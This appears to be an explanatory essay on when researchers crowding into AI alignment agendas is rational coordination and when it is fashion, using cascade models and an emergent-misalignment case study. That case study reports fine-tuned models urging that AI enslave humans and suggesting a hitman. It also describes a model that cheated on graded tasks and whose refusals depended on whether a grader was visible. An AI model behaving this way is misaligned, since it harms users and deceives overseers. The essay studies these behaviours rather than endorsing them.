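# When Researcher Herding in AI Alignment Is Rational Coordination Rather Than Fashion

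## What is herding among researchers, and in what sense can it be rational?

Herding among researchers means choosing a line of research partly because other people have chosen it. It happens in every science. Within a few years of a new instrument or a striking result, a large share of a field may be working on one family of problems. This can produce common tools, repeated experiments and results that build on each other, but it can also draw far more people into a subject than it needs and leave better ideas untested.

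People often use "herding" as an accusation. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, uses the word only for an outcome in which one research programme has far more people than it should. By that definition herding is always excessive, so we can't call a crowd a herd without first deciding that it is too large. It is more useful to define herding neutrally, as following other researchers for any reason. Herding is rational coordination when it leaves the field better off, either because work on the subject is worth more when others share it or because others' choices provide real evidence. Fashion is herding sustained by visibility, reward or copied judgment, without such evidence or gains from working together.

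### Alignment research and its agendas

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist today. It is part of AI safety, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, defines as technical work to keep future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world".

Alignment research is divided into agendas, each with its own problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer. Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks break a trained model into components and work out what each one computes, hoping that people could then inspect a model for dangerous tendencies. Researchers who work on debate try to get trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems by having them argue, based on the idea that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly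 than false ones. Those in agent foundations use mathematics and philosophy to look for exact accounts of agency, optimisation and concepts, which they want as building blocks for aligning very powerful systems later. Researchers on the Scientist AI agenda want to build models that help to explain the world but pursue no goals in it, instead of building agents. Much of a researcher's training in one agenda doesn't carry over to another, so the choice of agenda is hard to reverse.

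### Why people follow

A colleague's move to a new topic can be evidence about that topic, because people who move have usually read papers and run pilot experiments that an onlooker has not. Emergent misalignment is probably an example. Researchers discovered that fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on one narrow antisocial task can make it deceptive or harmful in situations that the training never covered. The *Shallow review* describes this as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work" and lists seventeen outputs from it. Anyone choosing a project in 2025 could see that researchers working on it were getting results, which was a fair reason to expect that a newcomer would too.

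Other researchers' choices are good evidence only to the extent that those researchers looked into the question themselves. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes information cascades, in which each person does best to follow those ahead whatever their own information suggests, so later choices add nothing to what the earlier ones revealed.

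A recent experiment with AI agents suggests how strongly visible choices can influence later ones. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and asked each agent which ones it would read in full. Half the agents also saw how many earlier agents in their own community of 100 had picked each paper. Those agents picked fewer papers (14.3 on average, against 17.3) and between them covered 73 papers instead of 90. The counts mostly strengthened preferences the agents already shared, since the two conditions ranked the papers almost identically. But in a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers a head start of five selections, and later agents picked them 60 percent of the time, against 14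 percent for papers without a head start.

The agents had no careers to advance and no joint project to contribute to. They responded to a number that, in the second experiment, was unrelated to the paper's quality. All of them ran on one model and spent no time reading, and human scientists often know why a colleague chose a topic, so the size of the effect should not be generalized to humans. Still, a crowd can evidently be right about the leading papers even when chance partly determines how its attention is distributed.

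Work on a research agenda may also be worth more because others share the agenda. Some alignment researchers build "model organisms" of misalignment, which are AI models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. A single laboratory can use such a model to show that a certain failure can happen. Once ten teams are building detectors, all ten can test them on the same model, and readers can compare the scores. A newcomer can therefore use the other teams' work and make things they can use. Sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's internal activity as a larger set of rarely active features, offer some of the same benefit, because a set trained by one team can serve everyone who studies that network. Economists call this increasing returns when each added researcher contributes more than the one before, which usually holds only up to some number of researchers. These gains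 come from working on the same agenda, even if it isn't the best one available, so they can also keep a field on a second-best agenda after a better one has appeared.

Researchers may also herd because working in a favored area brings jobs, funding and citations. A contributor to *A rocket interpretability analogy* (2024) argued that people copy those who visibly do well, and that wealth, confidence and a growing coalition were much more common in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) than among the older theorists, who admitted that the problem was hard and that they did not know how to solve it. This is one participant's partisan impression, but the job market offers firmer evidence. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), the AI company Anthropic employed the largest share of the field's safety talent in 2024, weighted by skill, and by 2026 a clear majority of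 it. A student who wants a salary has good reason to learn the methods that employer uses, even without an opinion on whether they will work. If an employer or funder has judged the agendas well, people who follow the rewards also benefit from a judgment they could not have made themselves.

Most researchers who join a popular agenda probably have a mixture of these motives, and counting how many people joined will not distinguish one motive from another. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) makes this point about cascades and a simple taste for conformity, where the behaviour looks very similar although the causes differ.

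### Good for the researcher and good for the field

A choice can make sense for the person who makes it and still harm the field, or the other way round. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, defend a strong version of this claim, that rational individuals may form an irrational group and irrational individuals may form a rational one. In their model, each scientist repeatedly chooses among actions of unknown value, such as testing one theory or another, and sees their own results and those of close colleagues. A rule for choosing that works well for an isolated scientist may work badly for a community. They add that the independence thesis has several versions, some true and some false, depending on the standards used to judge the individual and the group.

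Their standards concern finding the truth, but researchers also have to earn a living. In the table below, "sensible" therefore means sensible given what the person knows and needs.

| | The field gains | The field loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible for the researcher | A newcomer joins teams that share test models, publishes sooner, and makes the other teams' results easier to check | Each graduate takes a secure job, nearly all the secure jobs are in one agenda, and nobody tests the alternatives |
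| Not sensible for the researcher | A theorist clings to an unpopular agenda against the evidence and keeps it alive until others can test it properly | A newcomer with little computing power races a large laboratory to the same result and comes second |

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues cite Karl Popper, Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn, among others, for the idea that stubborn theorists can save good theories from being abandoned too early. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge scepticism about real cases of successful groups with irrational members, and they reinterpret even information cascades as a form of cooperation. Their doubt can be extended to the stubborn theorist. Someone who stays with a neglected agenda because the main one already has plenty of people is acting reasonably, at least if they care about the welfare of the field. They still bear the burden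 of a choice that benefits the field. Rewarding mavericks might fix that, though *The credit incentive to be a maverick* argues that using scientific credit to steer the mix of mavericks and followers is less straightforward than it looks, even in theory.

Wanting credit can also give researchers a reason to avoid a crowded problem, since one of the many others working on it may solve it first. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues cite several philosophers who think that credit-seekers may therefore spread themselves across rival programmes better than pure truth-seekers would.

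The upper right cell matters most, because nobody in it has made a mistake. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) shows how it can arise. In the paper's model, scientists decide whether to leave their ordinary work and race to solve one big problem, and whoever solves it first takes the whole prize. In one example, three linguists, Alice, Bob and Carol, might try to decipher an ancient inscription. Their abilities and resources are in the ratio 10 to 5 to 4. If Alice alone would need six months on average, Alice and Bob together would need four, and all three would need a little over three.

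At the example's entry cost, Carol stays out. If that cost were a quarter lower for everyone, she would join, because she would have about a one in five chance of winning a large enough prize. But that chance would come entirely out of Alice's and Bob's chances. Everyone else would get an answer less than a month sooner and lose whatever she would otherwise have done with her time. If the three were developing a vaccine instead of working on an inscription, the month might well be worth that loss. For many problems it would not be, but Carol would still join, because she weighs her own odds of winning and not the time she saves.

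In the same model, too few people can end up working on a problem. Bergstrom and colleagues give a second example, in which two microbiologists face a two-stage problem whose second stage is costly to enter. If they can publish the first stage separately, the weaker one collects what credit they can from it and drops out, and the other finishes alone. If only a full solution counts, both stay to the end, and the expected benefit to society is about 8 percent higher. Crowding is therefore not always harmful in the model. The model also leaves out increasing returns, since researchers in it help each other only by publishing, so it fits an agenda where several teams compete for one result better than one where they build on common tools.

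### What one more person adds

The month that Carol saves is her marginal contribution, which is what one more researcher adds to an agenda, as opposed to the average achievement of those already there. An agenda with a hundred people and an excellent record may have little left for the next researcher to do. A neglected agenda with no record may offer its second researcher a great deal, or nothing if it needs ten people before it yields anything useful. A newcomer who looks only at past success, which is usually the easiest thing to see, will sometimes misjudge all three cases.

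Researchers face a choice between exploration, which means testing options of unknown value, and exploitation, which means working on the option that now looks best. A field needs both, because it has to explore to learn whether it picked the right option and exploit to finish anything. A single person can hardly do both well, but a field can by having some people do each. The way a field spreads its total effort over agendas is its research portfolio.

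The value of a research portfolio depends on how its parts overlap as well as on their individual merits. In Strevens's example, two cures for a disease help some of the same patients, so having both is better than having one, but the combined benefit is less than the sum of what each would do alone. Two alignment methods overlap in the same way when they catch some of the same failures. Scientists mostly choose their own programmes, and nobody assigns them with such overlaps in mind. Grant agencies can draw people towards neglected areas, but Strevens regards their influence as tiny compared with that of an imaginary superintendent who could allocate everyone.

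### Why alignment is a hard case

In medicine, a drug that doesn't work eventually fails its trial, and researchers move on. Alignment researchers have weaker evidence of whether a method works. Many of them want methods that will work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but nobody can test this before such a system exists, so they measure substitutes. Some of the results are encouraging. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how closely they follow their developers' written specifications, though the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

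Researchers disagree about how much such measures reveal. In *PSA*, a short forum post from June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) remarked that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligence. One researcher replied that many lessons from current systems will probably remain important and that it would be "a huge mistake" to write off incremental work, but granted a real chance that incremental methods break down when AI progress becomes very fast. Another participant set out the opposing case, that what works on today's models may reveal little about much stronger ones, and that people who want to align today's models will drift towards methods that depend on the models being weak. Evidence that would settle this may arrive very late. In the meantime, researchers rely on each other's opinions more than chemists would need to, and those opinions are based on the same substitute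 measures.

Time may also be short. The *Shallow review* lists dates that company leaders have given, including March 2028 for advanced AI and 2030 for superintelligence. A theoretical programme that needs fifteen years would be of little use on that schedule, which is a reason to put people on whatever already works. But if the field committed to the wrong agenda, it would have no time to start again. *Have we already lost?* says that none of the ambitious technical agendas had been a massive success by April 2026. That could mean the agendas are poor, or that they needed more people or more years.

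The field is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. Such totals depend heavily on which work is counted. The researcher who replied to Nguyen and Barnett counted a few hundred people in direct alignment work, whereas the *Shallow review* estimates more than 500 in one category alone, the teams that adjust models' behaviour at the large companies. The review lists more than seventy separate lines of work. If McAleese's 600 people were spread evenly over them, each would have about eight, which may be too few for an agenda that needs large experiments. In a field this small, a few dozen people following a friend's advice or a job advertisement can also leave one agenda with almost no researchers and supply most of another's.

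A herd counts as coordination only if the field does better with the crowd than it would with some of its members working elsewhere, and only if the reason is evidence or gains from shared work. If the reason is evidence, a fair number of members must have examined the agenda themselves before joining. If it is shared work, newcomers must use what others have built and produce things that others use. In either case, the next person to join must add more there than they would in the best understaffed agenda. People would also have to start leaving if the results turned bad, even if jobs were still plentiful.

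## What does a field gain when many people work on the same thing?

The gains from working on the same problem, such as shared tools and repeated experiments, grow at different rates as more people join, and some don't require everyone to work on the same agenda.

### Tools that many people use

Suppose a piece of software takes five researcher-years to build and saves each user half a year. With four users, it saves only two years. With ten, the field breaks even, and with forty it gains fifteen years. If researchers were spread evenly across alignment agendas, each agenda would have only about eight people, and a tool that served just one agenda would take more time to build than it saved.

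By the same arithmetic, useful tools often go unbuilt. A team of four that builds the software for its own use loses three years, while everyone who adopts it later gains. The builder therefore has to be someone who cares about all the users, such as a government institute.

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models, in May 2024. Researchers use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, and score and log the results. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and a companion project offers over 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, another evaluator, built its platform for large test runs on top of Inspect. The download tracker pepy.tech lists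 115.5 million total downloads of the *inspect-ai* package, with 3.7 million in the latest 30 days, but the count includes repeated downloads by automated systems, so it is a poor guide to the number of users.

People who study deception, sabotage or dangerous knowledge can all use Inspect without sharing an agenda. A tool is a reason to crowd into one agenda only if people working on other agendas can't use it, as with much of the software that interpretability researchers built for sparse autoencoders.

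### Building on earlier results

The clearest measurement of how much a shared resource speeds up later work comes from biology. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which collect, authenticate and distribute living material such as cell lines. These centres tend to hold material from important discoveries, and papers about those discoveries attract more citations anyway. To avoid this bias, Furman and Stern studied three collections that moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre, because their host institutions ran short of money or the scientist in charge changed jobs. They linked 108 articles to this material, matched each with a comparison article from the same journal and year, and tracked both groups' yearly citations before and after the move.

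After the move, the linked articles received 57 to 135 percent more citations than expected from the comparison articles, depending on the statistical model. There had been no clear upward trend in the nine years before. The gain grew from about 40 percent soon after the move to more than 125 percent ten years later. Citations to related papers by the same authors also rose, which suggests that scientists had not merely switched from citing those papers to citing the one named in the centre's catalogue.

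Reliability seems to be part of the explanation. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a citation gain of 116 percent for articles in lesser-known journals and 70 percent for those in leading ones. The difference makes sense if readers had more doubts about the lesser-known results until they could get authenticated material. Scientists could already obtain the cells from the smaller collections, so the study measures the benefit of easier access and better authentication. Citations show how often people use a result, but only roughly how much they learn from it.

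With that caveat, the returns look large. In their slides for a 2007 meeting, *A Penny for your Quotes?*, Furman and Stern (2007) estimated that a dollar spent depositing material produced three to ten times as many citations as a dollar spent on another experiment. So a field may gain more by making its existing results usable than by starting one more project. The resource also didn't draw biologists into a single topic. After the transfer, citations from articles spanning several subjects rose by more than 150 percent, while those from single-subject articles fell slightly.

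### Catching errors and comparing methods

Sharing can also spread mistakes. From the 1960s to the 1990s, HeLa cells, which all descend from Henrietta Lacks's tumour, contaminated dozens of cell lines that scientists believed to be distinct. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators cast doubt on decades of cancer research when they documented the contamination. Two laboratories that ran the same experiment on the same contaminated cells could agree and both be wrong. A replication can catch this kind of error only if it changes the faulty component, in this case the cells.

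The benefit of replication also shrinks quickly as more people do it. If each independent check has a 30 percent chance of exposing a mistake, five checks together have an 83 percent chance. A tenth check would add about one percentage point. A field therefore needs several teams to check an important result, but seldom dozens.

When teams use the same benchmark, a fixed test that every team runs in the same way, each new team adds more possible comparisons between methods than the one before. Scores from two teams allow one comparison, scores from five allow ten, and scores from ten allow forty-five, though many of these comparisons won't be of interest to anyone.

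Machine learning has relied on benchmarks more than most sciences. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) credits the field's striking progress to "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers publish their data and code and compete on public tasks with leaderboards, so anyone can rerun the leading method, change one thing and see whether the score improves. In a passage quoted by the non-profit 2i2c, Donoho compares this to a financial exchange, except that people contribute and take away code, data and results, and the exchange produces criticism from the whole community instead of prices.

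Progress in the fields that adopted these practices has been "dramatically more rapid", according to *Data Science at the Singularity*. This is a historical argument, without a comparison group like Furman and Stern's. Computing power and investment grew over the same years, and nobody knows how machine learning would have done without leaderboards. The mechanism is still plausible, since researchers quickly abandon a method that fails on the public task. But an alignment benchmark is only a proxy, and if it is a bad one, ten teams can raise their scores on it without making anything safer.

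Replication and comparison both need more than one team, and some agendas need many more before they produce any results. An agenda with too few teams can look worthless only because it is small.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

These gains depend on researchers being able to use one another's work. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of aligning very capable AI, argued that the leading alignment researchers mostly can't. He said researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. According to Soares, however, each person with real vision and drive who entered the field pushed in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early theorists, and thought that John Wentworth, another theorist, had not sped up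 either of them. Soares thought assistants and like-minded partners could perhaps double such a person's speed. He had also tried several times to get research leaders to work in one direction, and had failed.

Soares regarded this as a normal and healthy way for a field to begin, but he worried about time. In a toy model that he called crappy, every approach succeeds, but only after 30 years of study. Adding new approaches saves no time in this model, because the first success still arrives 30 years after the first approach started.

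That result depends on every approach taking exactly the same time. One commenter suggested an exponential distribution instead, which describes a search that is equally likely to succeed in any year, however long it has gone on. If the mean is 30 years, the probability that an approach is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). The probability that n independent approaches are all unfinished is e^(−nt/30), so the first success comes after 30/n years on average. Ten teams would therefore take three years on average, whether they each tried a separate approach or pooled their efforts perfectly on one.

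Real research probably combines both models, with groundwork that nobody can skip followed by a search of uncertain length. If the groundwork takes a fixed 10 years and the search time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 years, the first of n approaches succeeds after an average of 10 + 20/n years. The table gives the average number of years until the first success.

| Number of independent approaches | Exactly 30 years each | Exponential, mean 30 | Fixed 10 plus exponential 20 |
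|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |

If each approach takes a fixed time, opening more approaches doesn't help, so a field should concentrate as far as colleagues can speed each other up. The doubling in speed that Soares thought possible would cut 30 years to 15. If the times are exponentially distributed, concentrating can at best match spreading out, and any friction between colleagues makes it worse. But this second model overstates the benefit of exploration. In it, three hundred approaches would solve alignment in about five weeks, because nobody has to learn anything first.

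In the mixed version, the second approach saves ten years and the tenth only about twelve weeks. Putting several teams on one approach helps if it shortens the groundwork. Suppose a field has ten teams, and a second team on an approach halves the groundwork but doesn't help with the search. Ten separate approaches then take 10 + 20/10, or 12 years on average, while five approaches with two teams each take 5 + 20/5, or 9 years. If all ten teams work on one approach and the extra eight add nothing, they take 5 + 20, or 25 years. On these assumptions, the field should form small clusters.

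All of these calculations assume that every approach eventually works. Another commenter thought it more accurate to assume that most directions lead almost nowhere, and that nobody can tell which ones without checking. If each direction has a one in ten chance of being workable, a field that puts everyone on one of them has a 10 percent chance of success, however many people join. If the field works on ten independent directions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same assumption and would succeed or fail together, the chance is again 10 percent.

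Other replies disputed Soares's observation. One commenter pointed out that several groups were already working in parallel on interpretability and on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. The commenter also suggested that a direction that attracts nobody for many years may be unproductive. Another blamed incentives, saying that academic reviewers force authors to build on earlier work, whereas alignment forums reward people for inventing their own frameworks. The replies also argued that failed research teaches the field about the problem, so later researchers start closer to a solution even if they use none of the earlier results directly.

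Soares's examples also favour the conclusion. They are people who opened new directions, and Soares had set aside those who do incremental work as unlikely to change much. But the people who extend someone else's programme are the ones whose efforts stack. The argument is therefore more convincing for early theoretical work than for experimental agendas, where a newcomer can download another team's models on the first day.

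### The case of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a good example of an experimental topic on which many teams converged. In 2025 Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, using 6,000 synthetic programming tasks. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the study, gives the main results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

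Other teams soon made the effect easier to study. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises work that replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. These caused broad misalignment in three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Researchers could also produce it by training a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest add-ons that can change a model's behaviour. A university group could now make its own misaligned model, and people with other interests began to use such models as test beds. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for instance, tests a way to correct a model by adjusting its internal activity. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent,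 and their method brought the rate down to between 20 and 25 percent.

Not everyone could reproduce the effect reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in those with more than 200 billion parameters, although other studies had found it in smaller models. The format of the training data may explain part of the difference. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) changed the format of several training sets but kept their content, for example by recasting medical advice as programming tasks, and the effect shrank by 52.5 percent on average.

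Researchers have also proposed competing explanations. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model had already learned. Researchers using sparse autoencoders found features that seemed to represent such a persona and could be used to steer the misbehaviour. Another team reported that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their internal activity. Others attribute the misbehaviour to the bad intent implied by the training data, or to the training process, which may produce broad misbehaviour more easily than narrow.

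Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. They measured how far each test question lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal activity, and found that the fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Prompting a model to take on an evil persona produced no such pattern. The shared direction also did not generalise beyond the advice data. In one model, the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice version made it more misaligned. Two months earlier, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) had also reported that a model's activity before fine-tuning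 can predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. Results from two groups therefore support this part of the explanation.

Meanwhile, researchers also worked on prevention. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction during fine-tuning that asks for the bad behaviour. The behaviour then becomes tied to that instruction and appears less often without it. Other methods limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. Stopping training earlier may also help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned their intended task before they became misaligned, and early stopping prevented the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90 percent of task performance.

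*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects several limits of these methods from other teams' work. Suitable prompts can still elicit misbehaviour from inoculated models. In settings other than emergent misalignment, inoculation made 2 of 6 models more compliant with explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Three methods in practical use reduced misalignment, but particular triggers, including harmless prompts, still produced some of it. A developer who ran only the standard tests could miss this remaining misalignment.

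Some early conclusions about reversing the effect turned out to be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an initial finding that a few good examples erased misalignment almost at once, then traces most of that result to differences in the length of the training responses. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could push models back and forth between misalignment and alignment. They caught this mistake themselves, but anyone else studying realignment now has a reason to check for it.

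By late 2026, emergent misalignment was easier to produce than to measure. Most studies still followed the original procedure, in which a language model grades answers to a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten. The results depend on the choice of questions and grader, and a model that has only become less competent can look misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark meant to address these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and it compares each model with its state before fine-tuning. The team tested 200 fine-tuned models, made by training eight open models on thirteen datasets and, as controls, on harmless versions of twelve of them. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

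How far misbehaviour spreads from the training task is also unsettled. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment, published by Qi and colleagues in August 2026, in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet unless the prompt announced a grade and the grader was clearly visible.

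A single team could have published the 2025 discovery and tested it on a few more models. It probably could not have tested so many models and prevention methods in under two years, and a team that believed the persona account would have had little reason to look for data that contradicted it. Li and colleagues could challenge that account quickly because they had the original insecure-code data, the three advice datasets and a published method for extracting the misalignment direction. This is a clear case of stacking, even though the researchers disagreed.

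Researchers also repeated one another's work. Many papers showed that another kind of training data causes the effect, from unpopular aesthetic preferences to scatological answers, and measured it in much the same way. The first few showed that the effect was not peculiar to code, but later ones added less. Because the groups also used different models and training settings, their results were hard to compare, and Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test the rival explanations against each other. A common benchmark would have helped much earlier. It was probably delayed for the same reason that nobody builds a tool that takes five years to make and saves each user half a year. Everyone would have benefited, but any single team could publish sooner by testing one more training set.

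## How can researchers copy each other sensibly and still mislead the field?

When a researcher follows colleagues into an agenda, any evidence they had for a different one usually stays private. A field can therefore settle on the worse agenda even though its members together knew enough to pick the better one. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly, and gave academics' choice of "hot" topics as an example. Bikhchandani and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

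### How a cascade starts

Suppose one of two agendas, A and B, is better, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the better one. Researchers choose between them in turn. Each has run a private pilot study, which points to the better agenda 70 percent of the time. They can see which agendas earlier researchers chose, but not the results of those researchers' pilots.

Bayes' rule is the correct way to weigh such evidence. A researcher multiplies the odds that A is better by how much more likely the evidence would be if A were better than if B were. A pilot that favours A multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a pilot that favours B multiplies them by 3/7.

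Dana chooses first. Her pilot favours A, so her odds that A is better go from 1:1 to 7:3, or 70 percent, and she joins A. Eli can infer her result from her choice. If his own pilot also favours A, his odds are 49:9, or 84 percent, and he joins her. If it favours B, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose that Eli joins A, and that Farah's pilot favours B. She doesn't know whether Eli had evidence for A or tossed a coin. If A is better, the chance that both earlier researchers would choose A is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595. If B is better, the chance that both would choose A is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195. Their choices multiply the odds on A by about 3.05. Farah's pilot multiplies them by 3/7, which leaves odds of 1.31 to 1, or a 57 percent chance that A is better, so she should join A even though her own pilot favours B.

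Gus comes next. He knows that Farah would have joined A whatever her pilot showed, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he joins A too, as does everyone after him. Three hundred people may end up working on A because of one or two pilots.

### How often the crowd is wrong

For pilots with accuracy p, the first two researchers can end up in three ways:

- Both choose the better agenda, with probability p(1+p)/2.
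- Both choose the worse one, with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2.
- They split, with probability p(1−p), and the next two people start afresh.

If W is the long-run chance of a wrong cascade, then W = (1−p)(2−p)/2 + p(1−p)W. Solving for W gives (1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)), which is about 25 percent when p is 0.7. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that ten people choose without starting one is about 0.04 percent.

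The table compares this with what the same researchers could achieve by putting their pilots together and taking a majority vote.

| Accuracy of each pilot | Error of one researcher alone | Chance of a wrong cascade | Error of a majority vote of 3 pilots | Error of a majority vote of 11 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 1% |
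| 90% | 10% | 6% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A thousand researchers choosing in turn do only slightly better than one researcher alone, and worse than three who pool their results. However, the majority-vote figures assume that the pilots are independent. If all eleven researchers ran the same flawed benchmark, they would all be wrong together 30 percent of the time.

In an extreme example from Banerjee, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, and prior opinion very slightly favours restaurant A. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels the first person's, so the second person goes with prior opinion and chooses A, and everyone else follows. If the second person had acted on their own information, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after them. Banerjee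 calls the harm each follower does to later people a "herd externality". In a large enough population, everyone might agree in advance to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices.

Who chooses first also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies them at once, even if the first person's information is only slightly better than anyone else's. From the third person on, everyone would be better off if the first person were slightly less reliable than the rest, because the second person would then use their own information. This is a concern when a well-known alignment researcher announces a new direction early. The announcement may be good evidence, but it can also keep other people's evidence from coming out.

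### Do published reasons prevent cascades?

Farah had trouble because she could see Dana's and Eli's choices but not their reasons. If they had published their pilots, she might still have joined A, but she would have published her own result in favour of B. Enough later results like hers would have moved the field to B. In the model, making the evidence visible changes nothing until the point where a cascade would otherwise have begun, but from then on it lets people correct a mistake.

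Publishing papers should make scientists much less prone to cascades than restaurant customers, but only if some readers check the evidence and say so when they disagree. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect a theory's adoption to depend on the reputation of its early supporters, because even among physicists, few can carefully examine the evidence for every major theory, and the rest have to accept other people's overall verdicts. Someone who sees forty papers on an agenda and takes the number as a recommendation is in Farah's position. Cascades can form even when people see only a running total of earlier choices.

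A newcomer to alignment can often find out in a few days whether a published technique works on a current model, but not whether it will help with superintelligence. Cascades are therefore more likely to form over which agendas matter than over which experiments worked. Researchers who try an agenda and drop it also seldom write up why, so the published record overrepresents the people who stayed.

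Sharing data may not be enough if people also dislike standing out. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* models scientists who see their neighbours' experimental results and update on them correctly, but who also get a small reward for each neighbour who acts as they do and an equal penalty for each who doesn't. Suppose the reward is 0.02, and a scientist believes that method A works 50 percent of the time and method B 60 percent. If six neighbours use A and two use B, A is worth 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58 to the scientist and B is worth 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52, so the scientist uses A and produces no new data on B. In general, this preference for conformity made the simulated communities less likely to agree on the truth. One of the paper's historical examples is Charles Maitland, a Scottish surgeon who knew in the 1720s that variolation, an early form of inoculation, protected people against smallpox,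 but still hesitated to perform it in front of his colleagues.

Conformity did better in an earlier model by Zollman, which the paper also describes. In that model, everyone first states an opinion based on their private information, then adopts the majority view among their neighbours. This often makes the group more accurate, because the majority view combines independent evidence. A funder could get some of the same benefit by asking reviewers to rate agendas before they see each other's ratings.

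### Why a little public evidence can end a cascade

Cascades are easy to break because so little evidence supports them. However many people have followed Dana and Eli, the choices so far still amount to odds of only about 3 to 1 for A. Suppose someone publishes a result in favour of B. If such results are right more than 57 percent of the time, the next researcher whose pilot favours B should choose B. A public result can therefore break the cascade even if it is weaker evidence than a single pilot.

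Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much repeated publication helps. If private evidence is right 75 percent of the time and nothing is ever published, the thousandth person has a 0.81 probability of being in a correct cascade. An average of one public result per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. Once a cascade has begun, new public evidence benefits everyone. But a weak result released before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because later people can then infer less about private evidence from the first choices.

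Unlike a cascade, a crowd usually becomes more stable as it grows if people gain from doing what others do or are penalized for differing. If researchers stay with a crowded agenda after several bad public results, something other than a cascade is probably keeping them there.

### Protecting a reputation

One alternative explanation is concern for reputation. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued that managers sometimes ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations in the labour market. This copying is rational for the managers but inefficient for society.

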